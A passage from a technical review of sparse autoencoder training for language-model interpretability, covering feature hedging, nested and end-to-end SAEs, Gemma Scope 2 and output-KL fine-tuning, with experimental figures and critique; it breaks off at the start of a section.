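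Absorption comes from the pressure for sparsity and gets worse in wider SAEs, while hedging comes from the reconstruction loss and gets worse in narrower ones, so changing the width to reduce one worsens the other. The forum version of *Feature Hedging* trained nested SAEs with dictionaries of 3, 12 and 20 latents on the kind of artificial data that Bussmann and colleagues had used. The three parent latents kept firing but included components of their children. Bussmann and colleagues had seen little such overlap, possibly because they drew new dictionary sizes at random for every batch, so their parent latents trained alongside varying numbers of other latents.

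To look for hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues relied on the idea that giving a missing feature its own latent should remove that feature from the others. Their test had four steps:

1. Train an SAE on 250 million tokens.
2. Add 64 new latents to one copy, and train both copies on another 250 million tokens.
3. For each original latent, find the difference between its decoder directions in the two copies.
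4. Measure how much of this difference lies in the space spanned by the new latents, and subtract the amount that lies in the space spanned by 64 random directions.

The experiments mainly used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with SAEs of 128 to 65,536 latents. The hedging score was far higher in SAEs with 4,096 or fewer latents than in larger ones, and it never reached zero. The smallest dictionary in Bussmann and colleagues' nested SAEs has 2,048 latents, which is within the range where hedging was severe. In one SAE, a new latent fired on links to style sheets in web pages. The existing latent that lost most of the new latent's direction fired on "rel", an HTML attribute those links use. This is the parent–child pattern expected from hedging.

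The scores probably overstate hedging, because random directions are as weak a control here as in Gurnee's test. Even without hedging, new latents and changes to old ones may both lie along the directions in which activations vary most. This affects the absolute scores more than the example of the "rel" latent, where the meanings of the two latents are also consistent with hedging.

Hedging could contribute to functional error. If a punctuation latent's direction includes part of the comma direction, the latent adds some of that direction to the reconstruction of a semicolon, although the original activation has none. Latent activations can't be negative, so the SAE can remove this addition only with another latent that points partly the opposite way. Engels and colleagues would class what remains as introduced error, which they suspect is the main source of nonlinear error. Chanin and colleagues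 didn't measure how hedging affects the model's predictions, so how much of the functional error it causes is unknown.

### Snap loss and balanced weights

Because hedging lowers the mean squared error (MSE), the forum version of *Feature Hedging* proposed snap loss, which switches from MSE to the plain distance ‖x − x̂‖ partway through training. In the one-latent example, the average distance is 0.050 for the correct direction and 0.083 for the tilted one, so minimizing distance favors the correct direction, unlike minimizing MSE. Training on distance from the start is risky because a latent can get stuck pointing at the sum of the two features. Training with MSE first brings the latent close to the right direction before the switch.

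Snap loss removed hedging in small artificial examples and in nested SAEs trained on the artificial tree. It failed when correlated features appeared more often and when the parent never appeared without one of its children. In SAEs trained on language models, whether ordinary or nested, it made no visible difference to variance explained at a given L0 or to any SAEBench score. The post suggests that hedging in real models is either too strong for snap loss to fix or too weak for the tests to detect.

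Absorption makes the parent's encoder respond negatively to the child, and hedging makes it respond positively. In the later paper, Chanin and colleagues try to make the two effects cancel by multiplying each dictionary's error by its own weight. With no weight on the smaller dictionaries, the SAE is an ordinary one and suffers from absorption, while too much weight causes hedging. On artificial data with one parent and three equally common children, a weight of 0.25 on the smaller dictionary gave almost perfect latents. When the children differed in frequency, no single weight worked for all of them.

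They then trained nested SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B, with ten random seeds for each setting. Each dictionary's weight was a fixed multiple of the next larger one's. With a multiple of 0.75, the smallest of the five dictionaries had a weight of about 0.32. This setting did better than both ordinary SAEs and equally weighted nested SAEs on sparse probing, feature splitting and TPP, and kept absorption low. SCR was higher with larger multiples, and they couldn't explain why it differed from TPP, since the two metrics should measure the same thing.

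They tested the quality of the latents but not the model's loss. However, Bussmann and colleagues had also found that putting less weight on the smaller dictionaries improved CE loss, so balanced SAEs may have lower functional error than equally weighted ones. Other researchers have tried to improve nested SAEs with gradients from the model's output. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) is one example, and it also says that nested training does not fix some of the faults of SAEs.

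### Gemma Scope 2

Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (December 2025) used nested training at a much larger scale. It is a free collection of SAEs and related tools for the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Every layer has SAEs at the same three sites as in the first Gemma Scope, with about 16,000 or 262,000 latents. It covers more settings at four depths in each model, including residual-stream SAEs with a million latents. The SAEs for the chat models started as copies of the base-model SAEs and were then trained further on the chat models' own responses.

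McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in the technical paper for *Gemma Scope 2*, describe JumpReLU SAEs whose training combines reconstruction error with two penalties. One is a rescaled version of the penalty that Rajamanoharan and colleagues had offered for keeping L0 near a target, L*:

L0 penalty = λ (2/L*) (‖h‖₀ − L*)²

One penalty is zero when the SAE uses the target number of latents and grows as the number moves away from the target in either direction, so training also discourages using too few. The other penalizes latents that fire on a large share of tokens. In an aggressive form, it eliminated every latent that fired on more than 10% of tokens. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says the team also used "a version of Matryoshka loss" to reduce absorption.

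The frequency penalty may work against both fidelity and nesting. Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggested that discouraging high-frequency latents might make an SAE raise the model's loss more. The nested loss favors latents that are useful on many tokens, and these tend to fire often. In an SAE for the 1-billion-parameter model, McDougall and colleagues found that latents early in the order fired more often than later ones, although the order didn't strictly follow frequency.

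McDougall and colleagues measured how much each SAE raises the model's CE loss on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens. They plot the results against L0 and give no individual figures in the text. As in the first Gemma Scope, the increase was consistently largest for residual-stream SAEs. On the 1-billion-parameter model, wider SAEs and higher L0 improved fidelity without much effect on automated interpretability scores. McDougall and colleagues don't compare SAEs trained with and without the nested loss or the frequency penalty, so we can't tell from their results how much either reduces fidelity. The open problems they list include whether nested SAEs resolve feature splitting and how much the features that SAEs miss matter in practice.

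McDougall and colleagues trained most of these SAEs on reconstruction error (MSE) alone. After this main training, they fine-tuned "a select few" on a mixture of MSE and output KL, to make the latents more relevant to the model's predictions. They report no separate results for the fine-tuned SAEs and don't mark them in the table of released models.

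## End-to-end training on the model's output

In May 2024, Braun and colleagues began training SAEs on the model's output instead of on reconstruction, which is how local SAEs are trained. In the middle of GPT-2 small, their end-to-end (e2e) SAEs raised the model's loss less than half as much as local SAEs with the same number of active latents. But the plain e2e version reconstructed its own layer and all later layers much worse than a local SAE, and it learned different latents each time it was trained. Adding a penalty for errors at later layers fixed most of these problems but left a large error at the SAE's own layer.

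### Three losses for the same SAE

Braun and colleagues used one design throughout, with a ReLU encoder, an L1 penalty and decoder directions of length 1. Only the target of the reconstruction changed:

local loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

e2e loss = output KL + λ‖h‖₁

e2e+ds loss = output KL + λ‖h‖₁ + β/(L − l) × Σ ‖x⁽ᵏ⁾ − x̂⁽ᵏ⁾‖²

The "ds" stands for downstream. The sum runs over the layers k after the SAE's layer l, in a model with L layers. x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the original activation at layer k, and x̂⁽ᵏ⁾ is the activation at layer k when the reconstruction replaces x at layer l. The coefficient β sets how much these later errors count.

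Neither e2e loss contains ‖x − x̂‖², the error at the SAE's own layer, but the downstream term does constrain x̂ indirectly. Each block of the model adds its output to the residual stream, so the error at the next layer is

x⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ − x̂⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = e + (block's output on x − block's output on x̂)

The SAE's error e therefore carries over to the next layer unless the change in the block's output happens to cancel it.

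### One training step

Each step uses a batch of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens:

1. Run the original model on the batch. Store the activation x at the SAE's layer, the next-token distribution p and, for e2e+ds, the activations at the later layers.
2. Pass x through the SAE to get the latent activations h and the reconstruction x̂.
3. Put x̂ in place of x on every token and run the remaining layers, which gives a new distribution q.
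4. Compute the output KL between p and q, the L1 penalty and, for e2e+ds, the errors at the later layers.
5. Work backwards from the loss through the later layers to the SAE, and update only the SAE's weights.

The language model stays frozen. Braun and colleagues contrast this with an earlier method that trained the model's weights together with a sparse dictionary because the model performed too poorly when its weights were frozen.

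The two objectives differ in the gradients they give the reconstruction x̂. For small errors, the output KL is about ½eᵀFe, so KL training pushes x̂ in the direction Fe, whereas MSE training pushes it in the direction 2e. In the earlier example, where F = diag(4, 0.01), an error of (0.1, 0.1) gives an MSE push of (0.2, 0.2), which is equal in both directions. The KL push is (0.4, 0.001), which is 400 times stronger in the direction that affects the output more. The backward pass through the model recomputes the KL push for every token and includes the effect of each error on later tokens' predictions.

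E2e training is slower than local training. Braun and colleagues trained a local SAE at layer 2 in 3 hours 45 minutes on a single GPU, since it needs only the first layers of the model. The e2e SAE at that layer took 12 hours 24 minutes because every step also ran forwards and backwards through the remaining layers. At layer 10, where few layers remain, the times were 5 hours 19 minutes and 10 hours 12 minutes. Overall, e2e training took roughly 2 to 3.5 times as long. The downstream term added less than ten minutes. E2e training also needs whole sequences in order, since later layers combine information across tokens, so it can't use the precomputed, shuffled activations that Karvonen describes as typical for local training.

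### Fewer latents for the same loss

The main experiments used the residual stream of GPT-2 small at layers 2, 6 and 10. Each SAE started with 46,080 latents and trained on 400,000 sequences, or about 410 million tokens. Braun and colleagues varied the L1 coefficient so that they could compare SAEs with similar L0 or with similar increases in CE loss. At similar L0, the loss increases were as follows, with L0 in brackets:

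| Layer | Local | e2e | e2e+ds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.101 (18.4) | 0.043 (18.6) | 0.039 (17.9) |
| 6 | 0.228 (42.8) | 0.099 (39.7) | 0.124 (36.8) |
| 10 | 0.202 (74.9) | 0.131 (62.3) | 0.144 (70.2) |

The plain e2e SAE's loss increase was about 57% smaller than the local SAE's at layers 2 and 6, and 35% smaller at layer 10. L0 is only loosely matched, and at layer 10 the e2e SAE had fewer active latents, so the comparison understates its advantage there. At layer 6, for L0 between 50 and 300, both kinds of e2e SAE had less than 45% of the local SAE's loss increase.

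The advantage also shows up as sparsity. These three SAEs at layer 6 damage the model's predictions by similar amounts:

| SAE | L0 | Live latents | CE loss increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| e2e | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| e2e+ds | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The e2e+ds SAE is the one in the layer 6 row above, and its two loss figures come from different tables in the paper.

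Braun and colleagues tried giving the local SAEs more computation, but increasing the dictionary to 76,800 latents or doubling the training data made no noticeable difference to their trade-off between L0 and loss. They had chosen the architecture and training settings to suit local SAEs and reused them for the e2e ones, so the comparison probably isn't biased towards the new method. They found the same advantage for e2e SAEs in a one-million-parameter model trained on children's stories.

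However, their local SAEs are ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, which TopK and JumpReLU SAEs have since outperformed. We can't tell from these figures how much of the improvement would remain if both the e2e and local SAEs used a newer activation function. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) allows such a comparison because it uses TopK for both, at the same sparsity. It trains its e2e SAEs on output KL alone.

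It is harder to say whether having fewer live latents is good. Braun and colleagues count it as an advantage because researchers have fewer latents to study. But if an e2e+ds SAE has only 15,000 live latents out of 46,080, two thirds of its dictionary is unused, and Gao and colleagues treated dead latents as wasted capacity. The number of live latents also depends on training settings. Raising the learning rate reduced it for every type of SAE and, up to a point, did little harm to the trade-off between L0 and loss. At similar L0 in layer 6, the plain e2e SAE had more live latents than the local one (25,000 versus 21,000).

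### Are the latents as interpretable?

Braun and colleagues ran an automated interpretability test on about 200 latents from each SAE, using five strongly activating examples to write each description and 20 to check it. At similar L0, the average scores of e2e+ds and local SAEs differed by no more than 0.03 at any layer, and no difference was statistically significant. When the SAEs instead increased the loss by similar amounts, e2e+ds latents scored 0.08 higher at layer 2 and 0.10 higher at layer 6, with no clear difference at layer 10.

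The comparison at similar L0 is better evidence about the effect of the training objective, because the local SAE in the other comparison had about twice as many active latents. Its confidence intervals extend about 0.06 either side of the average, so a modest loss of interpretability could have gone undetected. Braun and colleagues report these scores only for e2e+ds and local SAEs, not for plain e2e SAEs, whose latents are the most doubtful for other reasons.

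The two SAEs also learn different kinds of latents. At layer 6, the local SAE had separate latents for "by" in phrases such as "led by", "stop by" and "Directed by", while the e2e+ds SAE had latents that fired on "by" or "from" in a broad range of contexts. In one region of a map of the two dictionaries, the local SAE had 67 latents that promote words for starting a new sentence, such as "Moreover" and "However", and the e2e+ds SAE had three. This fits the argument that MSE training uses capacity on distinctions that hardly affect predictions. But the pattern reversed in a region devoted mostly to the marker between documents, where the e2e+ds SAE had 48 latents and the local SAE had two.

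The decoder directions also suggest that the local SAE splits concepts into narrow variants more than the end-to-end SAEs do. Latents that split a concept this way tend to have similar directions, so Braun and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each latent's direction and that of its nearest neighbour in the same SAE. The average was 0.04 higher in the local SAE than in the e2e+ds SAE, and 0.17 higher than in the plain e2e SAE.

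### Error at the SAE's own layer

As the losses would lead us to expect, e2e SAEs reconstruct x poorly. Much of the error is in its length. The table gives the average length of the reconstruction as a fraction of the original activation's length, leaving out the first token of each sequence, whose activation is unusually large:

| Layer | Local | e2e | e2e+ds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
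| 6 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.15 | 0.32 |

A reconstruction with 31% of the activation's length has an error of at least 69% of the activation's length, even if it points in the same direction as the activation. The squared error of the e2e SAE at layer 6 must therefore average at least 48% of the activation's squared length. The minimum is 19% for the e2e+ds SAE and less than 1% for the local SAE.

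Such a large error can do little harm because GPT-2 applies layer normalization, which rescales the residual stream to a standard length before each block processes it. Each block therefore processes almost the same input whether it receives 0.31x or x. Shortening the reconstruction lowers the L1 penalty while barely increasing output KL. Training a TopK SAE wouldn't favor shorter reconstructions in this way, but output KL alone would still only weakly constrain their length.

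Shortening x can still do some harm, because layer normalization doesn't rescale the outputs that later blocks add to it. Suppose x has length 100 and the next block adds a vector of length 10. If the SAE shortens x to length 31 and the block's output stays the same, that output grows from 10% to 32% of x's length. Later layers then receive a different mixture of x and the block's output.

When Braun and colleagues normalized the activations before comparing them, the e2e SAEs explained much more of the variance than before, but still less than the local SAE did. The directions of their reconstructions were also less accurate. Some of the local SAE's greater accuracy comes from using about twice as many latents as the e2e SAEs, since the comparison was made at similar loss increases.

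One example shows that dropping information from the activation can be the right choice. At layer 10, the direction in which activations vary most almost exactly matches the direction of the unusually large activations on first tokens. The e2e+ds SAE reproduced this component accurately on first tokens (a correlation of 0.996 between the SAE's input and output) but poorly on all other tokens (0.262). To test whether this mattered, Braun and colleagues replaced the component on those other tokens with its value from unrelated text. The output KL was 0.01, lower than for any of the other 29 leading directions they tried. The local SAE reproduced the component faithfully and had a cluster of 593 latents pointing partly away from it, while the e2e+ds SAE had two latents in that cluster. Here the local error rose with little effect on the output, and the dictionary became simpler.

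### Different routes to the same output

The error at later layers is more troubling. The plain e2e SAE at layer 6 raised the model's loss by the same amount as the local SAE, but its reconstruction error was much higher at every later layer. The same was true at layers 2 and 10. Braun and colleagues infer that the model may be using different computations to reach its predictions.

Suppose a model reads "The capital of France is", represents "France" and "capital" at layer 6, and looks up "Paris" at layer 8. An SAE at layer 6 might learn a latent that detects this combination and writes "Paris" directly into the residual stream. The output would be right, so the KL would be low, but a researcher who studied the latent would wrongly conclude that the model had found the answer by layer 6. Comparing the layer 7 activations with and without the SAE would reveal the mistake, because "Paris"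 would be present only with the SAE.

High error at later layers doesn't prove that the model is using a different computational pathway. If part of the SAE's error lies along directions that no later block reads, the residual stream carries that part forward, and it adds to the squared error at every later layer without changing any computation. The measurements can't distinguish this harmless error from a change of pathway.

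Braun and colleagues trained pairs of SAEs with different random seeds and looked for each latent's closest match in the other SAE. Pairs of local SAEs learned similar directions, as did pairs of e2e+ds SAEs. Pairs of plain e2e SAEs learned quite different directions, although the seed made little difference to their L0 or loss increase. Evidently, many different dictionaries produce nearly the same output, and the e2e loss barely distinguishes between them. A researcher who interprets the latents from one training run therefore can't assume that another run would find the same ones, or that either set matches the features the model itself uses.

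Some of this variation could also come from directions that don't affect the output. Suppose two latents from different runs share the part that affects the output, which makes up 30% of each direction's squared length, while the rest lies along unrelated directions that have no effect. Their cosine similarity is only 0.3, even though they change the prediction in the same way. The L1 penalty discourages the part that has no effect, because the latent has to fire more strongly to compensate for it, but the KL term does not. Braun and colleagues' comparison counts all directions equally. Comparing latents only by their effect on the output would show how much of the disagreement comes from directions that don't affect it.

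According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026), different training runs of standard SAEs are also likely to give different dictionaries and latent activations. The paper proves that, for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct equally well while activating different latents. Two SAEs may therefore describe a given token differently even if their decoder directions are similar, which is the similarity Braun and colleagues measured.

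Longer training might also make e2e dictionaries from different seeds agree more. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained TopK SAEs on a small transformer that had learned a mathematical task. Their reconstruction loss levelled off by the 20th pass through the data, but agreement between dictionaries from different seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 passes. Liu's experiments didn't include SAEs trained on the model's output. Plain e2e SAEs were still improving when Braun and colleagues doubled the training data to 800,000 sequences, whereas local SAEs had gained little beyond 200,000.

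### What the downstream term repairs

Adding the downstream term reduced the error at later layers to almost exactly the local SAE's level at all three depths, with about half as many active latents. It also made the latents reproducible across seeds. Many of the e2e+ds latents resembled latents in the local SAE, but a separate group pointed in very different directions.

This fix had little effect on fidelity. At similar L0, the loss increase was slightly lower than the plain e2e SAE's at layer 2 and somewhat higher at layers 6 and 10. The fix also gives researchers much better evidence that the latents fit the model's normal computation. But the SAE still disturbs the later layers about as much as a local SAE does.

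The e2e+ds SAE still had error at its own layer. At layer 10, its reconstructions were only about a third as long as the original activations, and their direction was less accurate than the plain e2e SAE's. Braun and colleagues also gave the downstream term little weight at that layer, setting β to 0.05, compared with 2.5 at layers 2 and 6. They didn't tune the loss much, and they suggest weighting the later layers differently or adding the missing ‖x − x̂‖² term.

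A stronger downstream term isn't necessarily better. It measures squared distance at the later layers, so, like local training, it can penalize errors that have little effect on the model's output. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that this may bring back latents that matter less to the model's predictions.

### The Goodhart objection

A small increase in CE loss is weaker evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features when the SAE was trained end-to-end. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A local SAE isn't trained to keep this increase small, so if it reconstructs activations well and the model still predicts well, it has probably captured something the model uses. An e2e SAE will score well on this test whether it has found the model's own features or another way of producing the same output.

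Braun and colleagues reply that explaining more of a network's performance is part of what makes an explanation better, so researchers should optimize for it directly. This is a reasonable defence of the objective, but the CE loss increase is still a less useful test of SAEs trained this way. On that measure alone, their plain e2e SAEs would rank level with or ahead of e2e+ds SAEs at layers 6 and 10, and it wouldn't show that the plain e2e SAEs disrupt later layers or change with the seed.

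The downstream term addresses part of the objection, because it makes the training target harder to satisfy in the wrong way. But e2e+ds SAEs are trained to have low error at later layers, so that error is no longer an independent check on them. Tests that played no part in training are more informative, such as agreement between seeds, interpretability scores and performance on particular tasks.

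### Do e2e latents affect the output more?

If e2e training finds the directions that most affect the model's output, moving an activation along one of them should change the prediction more than moving it the same distance along a latent direction from a local SAE. Lee and Heimersheim tested this at layer 6 with the SAEs that Braun and colleagues released. For each token, they chose a latent that didn't fire anywhere in the sequence, added its decoder direction to the activation at lengths from 0 to 101, and measured the output KL. For scale, two unrelated activations at this layer are about 82 apart on average.

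They compared a local SAE (L0 of 30.9), an e2e SAE (27.5) and an e2e+ds SAE (31.4). The e2e latents affected the output least. Local latents had more effect than e2e+ds latents at short lengths, but the gap shrank as length increased. Latents from all three SAEs affected the output more than isotropic random directions did, but whether they had more effect than the improved random baseline depended on the type of SAE and its L0.

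Lee and Heimersheim were surprised by the result. They suggest that plain e2e directions are spread more evenly over the activation space, since Braun and colleagues had found them less clustered. This would fit the explanation of seed instability above. If 70% of a direction's squared length lies in a subspace to which the output is insensitive, a small step along the direction has only about 30% of the effect on KL that it would have if the output were sensitive to the whole direction.

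Lee and Heimersheim point out that comparing SAEs at the same L0 may disadvantage the e2e SAEs, because they explain more of the model's performance at that L0. In all three types, sparser SAEs had latents with stronger effects. Matching the loss increase instead would compare the e2e SAE with a local SAE that has more active latents and latent directions with weaker effects, and the ranking might change.

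A weaker effect per latent is consistent with the lower loss increase. An SAE can preserve the output better by choosing a better combination of latents for each token, even if no single latent has an unusually strong effect per unit of length. The experiment is evidence against the stronger claim that e2e training selects individually more influential directions. However, it tests latents in contexts where they don't normally fire, so it doesn't measure how much they contribute when they do.

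Lee and Heimersheim also extended the SAEs' errors beyond their natural length. For both kinds of e2e SAE, the output KL stayed low up to a length of about 50 and then rose steeply, while the curves for local SAEs stayed close to the random baseline. If the direction of the e2e error had no effect on the output, the KL would have stayed low. The steep rise may occur because the e2e error mostly shortens the activation. Such an error has little effect on the output until the activation is nearly zero, and extending the error further reverses the activation's direction.

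### Larger models and unfamiliar text

The evidence for Braun and colleagues' losses comes from GPT-2 small and one much smaller model. Karvonen has since trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with a mixture of output KL and MSE. Karvonen also calls this "end-to-end", although the MSE term penalizes the own-layer error that Braun and colleagues' losses do not. A good result with the mixed loss supports training on the output in general, but it doesn't show whether plain e2e SAEs on a larger model would take different paths through the later layers or vary with the seed. Karvonen reports that the compute required has limited the method's adoption, and the main response has been to look for substitutes that need less.

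There is also little evidence about how these SAEs perform on text unlike their training data. Braun and colleagues define a functionally important feature as one that helps explain the model's behaviour on the training distribution. An SAE may therefore drop information that rarely affects predictions on ordinary web text but is essential for another task.

The published conference version of the paper includes a partial test. Braun and colleagues used four kinds of artificial sentence in which the model has to choose the right verb form, such as "The athletes that the managers like do". They measured m, the average gap between the model's scores for the correct and incorrect verb, and computed

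faithfulness = (m with SAE − m ablated) / (m original − m ablated)

A score of 100% means the SAE leaves the average gap unchanged, and a higher score means the SAE makes the model more confident in the correct verb. The scores varied widely. In layer 10, at similar L0, the local SAE scored 69% on sentences like the example, compared with 89% for e2e and 84% for e2e+ds. In layer 6, however, the e2e+ds SAE scored only 79% on sentences like "The secretaries near the cars have", while the local SAE scored 93%.

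Braun and colleagues found no clear pattern and call the results inconclusive. Averaging how far the scores fall from 100% across the four kinds of sentence gives a slightly more orderly picture. These are the averages at similar L0, in percentage points:

| Layer | Local | e2e | e2e+ds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 6 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| 10 | 16 | 7 | 9 |

Plain e2e SAEs come closest to the original model at every layer when the SAEs are matched on L0, but this advantage disappears at layer 2 when they are matched on loss increase instead. The test covers only one grammatical skill, and each figure comes from one SAE and four sentence templates.

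In a follow-up at layer 6, Braun and colleagues kept only the latents that mattered most for the task and set the others to their averages. The plain e2e SAE needed fewer latents to reach a high score than the local and e2e+ds SAEs, which needed similar numbers. Plain e2e training may concentrate the relevant information efficiently. It could also be learning shortcuts, since the advantage vanished when training also required the activations in later layers to match.

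A simple further test would be to run e2e SAEs on text with typos. *At the Edge of Understanding* found that the reconstruction error of an SAE on GPT-2 rose with the number of typos. A similar rise for an e2e SAE would mean little by itself, because its reconstruction error is already large on ordinary text. It would be more useful to measure whether its output KL rises faster than a local SAE's as typos increase. If it does, the information that e2e training discards matters more on unfamiliar text than it did in training.

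## A short fine-tune on output divergence

SAEs seem to get most of the benefit of training on the model's output even when that training comes only at the end. In March 2025, Karvonen trained SAEs on MSE as usual and added output KL to the loss only for the last 25 million tokens. This cut the CE loss increase by 20% to 50%. In most settings, the SAEs matched ones trained on both losses throughout, and training took about half as long. The effect on the latents was mixed. Karvonen also argues that MSE-trained SAEs share an easily corrected source of functional error, but the experiments support a weaker conclusion.

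### How the fine-tune balances MSE and KL

The fine-tuning loss is

loss = ½ (MSE + α × output KL), with α = MSE / (output KL + 10⁻⁸)

Karvonen recalculates α for every batch. If a batch has an MSE of 2.0 and an output KL of 0.01, α is 200. The KL term then contributes 200 × 0.01 = 2.0, as much as the MSE, and the total loss is still 2.0. The 10⁻⁸ only prevents division by zero.

Keeping the total constant matters for SAEs with a sparsity penalty because researchers choose λ to suit a reconstruction loss of a certain size, and a much larger or smaller loss would change L0. In Karvonen's runs, the ratio of MSE to KL ranged from 50 to 1,000, depending on the model, the layer and whether the activations were normalized, so no single fixed weight would suit every SAE. The balancing didn't keep L0 perfectly steady in ReLU SAEs, so Karvonen also adjusted λ by 0.1% at each step, raising it when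 too many latents were active and lowering it when too few were.

The method works only if the training software treats α as a fixed number when it computes gradients, as Google DeepMind specifies for its later version. Otherwise α × KL would equal the MSE, and the gradient would be the same as for MSE alone.

The two terms contribute equally to the loss but push the reconstruction in different directions. In the earlier example, with F = diag(4, 0.01) and an error of (0.1, 0.1), MSE and KL are both about 0.02, so α is about 1. The MSE term pushes by (0.2, 0.2) and the KL term by (0.4, 0.001), and half their sum is about (0.3, 0.1). The mixed loss pushes about three times as hard in the sensitive direction as in the other, compared with 400 times for KL alone.

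### Why full end-to-end training costs more

End-to-end training runs the whole model at every step and can't reuse saved activations. Karvonen estimates how much more computation this takes, leaving out the SAE itself, for someone training six SAEs at a middle layer:

| Reason for the extra cost | Factor |
|---|---|
| Two forward passes and one backward pass, instead of one forward pass | 4 |
| Running the whole model instead of stopping halfway | 2 |
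| Repeating the work for each of the six SAEs | 6 |

Multiplying these gives 48, which Karvonen presents as an upper limit. An efficient implementation would need less, because the second forward pass and the backward pass only have to cover the layers after the SAE. If a backward pass counts as two forward passes, as in the factor of 4, this lowers the total to 30.

The difference in training time is smaller, because running and updating the SAE takes the same time under either loss. Karvonen's fine-tuned SAEs took about half as long to train as the full end-to-end ones, even though the MSE phase ran the whole model and didn't reuse activations. If that phase ran only the part of the model it needed and reused activations, Karvonen expects the fine-tune could easily save more than 90% of the training time.

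### Results on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M

Each SAE in the main comparison trained on 500 million tokens. The fine-tuned SAEs used MSE for 475 million and the mixed loss for the last 25 million, while the "E2E" SAEs used the mixed loss throughout. Karvonen trained TopK SAEs with about 65,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B, at four values of K (the number of active latents), and one smaller SAE with a K of 80 on Pythia-160M.

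The fine-tuned SAE did slightly better than the E2E one on Pythia-160M. On Gemma, it did as well or better at a K of 40, 80 and 160, but worse at a K of 20, where it was still improving when training ended. Karvonen suggests that very sparse SAEs may need a longer fine-tune or a different learning rate.

The comparison shows that adding KL late can work as well as including it throughout. It doesn't show how the fine-tune compares with either of Braun and colleagues' original losses, because this E2E baseline includes an MSE term that those losses leave out.

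The E2E SAEs may also have needed more training. At a K of 160, SAEs trained only on MSE matched or slightly beat them. Karvonen speculates that MSE is a simpler target that suffices when many latents are active. But the fine-tune still lowered the loss at that K, so there was a better solution that the E2E run hadn't found in 500 million tokens. Karvonen didn't retune the learning rate for E2E training, and Braun and colleagues had found that e2e SAEs keep improving with more data after local SAEs have levelled off. At 500 million tokens, the fine-tune is still the better choice in most of these settings, but full end-to-end training might overtake it with more.

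### What the MSE term adds

In an appendix, Karvonen fine-tunes the same TopK SAE once with KL alone and once with the mixture. The model's loss on held-out text was almost identical in both cases, but MSE was much higher with KL alone. Elsewhere the paper describes the mixture as more effective, which is true only of reconstruction.

The MSE term therefore barely increases functional error, and it prevents a large rise in reconstruction error at the SAE's layer. Training on KL alone must have added error along directions that barely affect the output. Because such errors hardly change the KL loss, training doesn't correct them, and they can build up as side effects of changes that improve the output.

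The mixture could still move some error elsewhere. An SAE that has finished training on MSE usually can't lower its KL without raising its MSE at least slightly, and Karvonen gives no figures for this rise. The paper also doesn't compare activations at later layers with and without the SAE, the test that revealed the problem with the plain e2e SAEs of Braun and colleagues.

### Does the functional error have one simple source?

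Karvonen tried several smaller corrections on one TopK SAE, which had 65,000 latents and a K of 80, at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The table compares their gains with that of the full fine-tune:

| What the training changes | Share of the fine-tune's gain |
|---|---|
| A rank-2 update to the SAE's weights | more than half |
| A low-rank linear layer after the SAE | about 60% |
| A small two-layer network after the SAE | about 60% |
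| Low-rank updates to every layer of the language model | slightly less than all |

A rank-2 update adds the product of two thin matrices, one with two columns and one with two rows, to a weight matrix. For this SAE's encoder, this leaves about 136,000 trainable parameters instead of 151 million. In the decoder, such an update can only shift reconstructions within a single plane.

When Karvonen trained the linear layer or the small network on top of an SAE that had already gone through the full fine-tune, the loss hardly improved. Karvonen infers that MSE training produces good features but leaves a common error that any of these methods can correct.

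For the linear layer, however, the lack of a further gain is almost guaranteed. The layer turns the reconstruction x̂ into x̂ + UVx̂, where U and V are small trained matrices. Since x̂ = Dh + a, the result is

(I + UV)Dh + (I + UV)a

which is the output of an SAE with a different decoder. The full fine-tune could already have learned nearly any such decoder, so there was little left for the linear layer to add.

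This doesn't apply to the two-layer network, which isn't equivalent to a new decoder. But its failure to add anything doesn't imply a common source of error. Suppose an SAE raises the loss by 0.10 nats, and 0.06 of this comes from content that 80 latents can't represent. If a good method removes most of the other 0.04, a method applied after it can add almost nothing, whether the 0.04 came from one source or from hundreds.

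The rank-2 result is better evidence that the correction is simple, because it shows that a few shared adjustments can recover much of the fine-tune's gain. But these adjustments correct only part of the functional error. If the full fine-tune closed 40% of the SAE's CE gap, a correction with 60% of that gain closed 24%. No method closed the remaining 60% of the gap, and nothing suggests that its source is simple.

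The linear layer's success also narrows down what the correctable error could be. Ideally, MSE training leaves an error that no linear function of the latent activations can predict, because adding such a function to the decoder would lower the MSE. This is true in every direction, however sensitive the output is to it. If the output were always sensitive to the same directions, the best decoder for MSE would therefore also be the best one for KL, at least for small errors, and a linear layer would not help.

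One possible explanation for the gain is that sensitivity varies between tokens. Suppose a latent should contribute 1 on half of its tokens and 2 on the other half, but the SAE can't tell them apart. MSE training settles on 1.5. If the output is nine times as sensitive on the tokens that need 2, the best value for KL is 1.9. Moving from 1.5 to 1.9 has these effects:

| | Contribution of 1.5 | Contribution of 1.9 |
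|---|---|---|
| Average squared error | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Average weighted by sensitivity | 1.25 | 0.45 |

On this account, the SAE's trade-off between errors is already right for MSE but wrong for the output, so further training on MSE wouldn't help. Karvonen's measurements slightly support this, since fine-tuning changed the decoder weights of TopK SAEs more than their encoder weights. But the gain could also come from incomplete MSE training or from errors too large for the quadratic approximation. Examining which directions or tokens the small updates affect would help to distinguish these explanations, but Karvonen doesn't do this.

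### Effects on the latents

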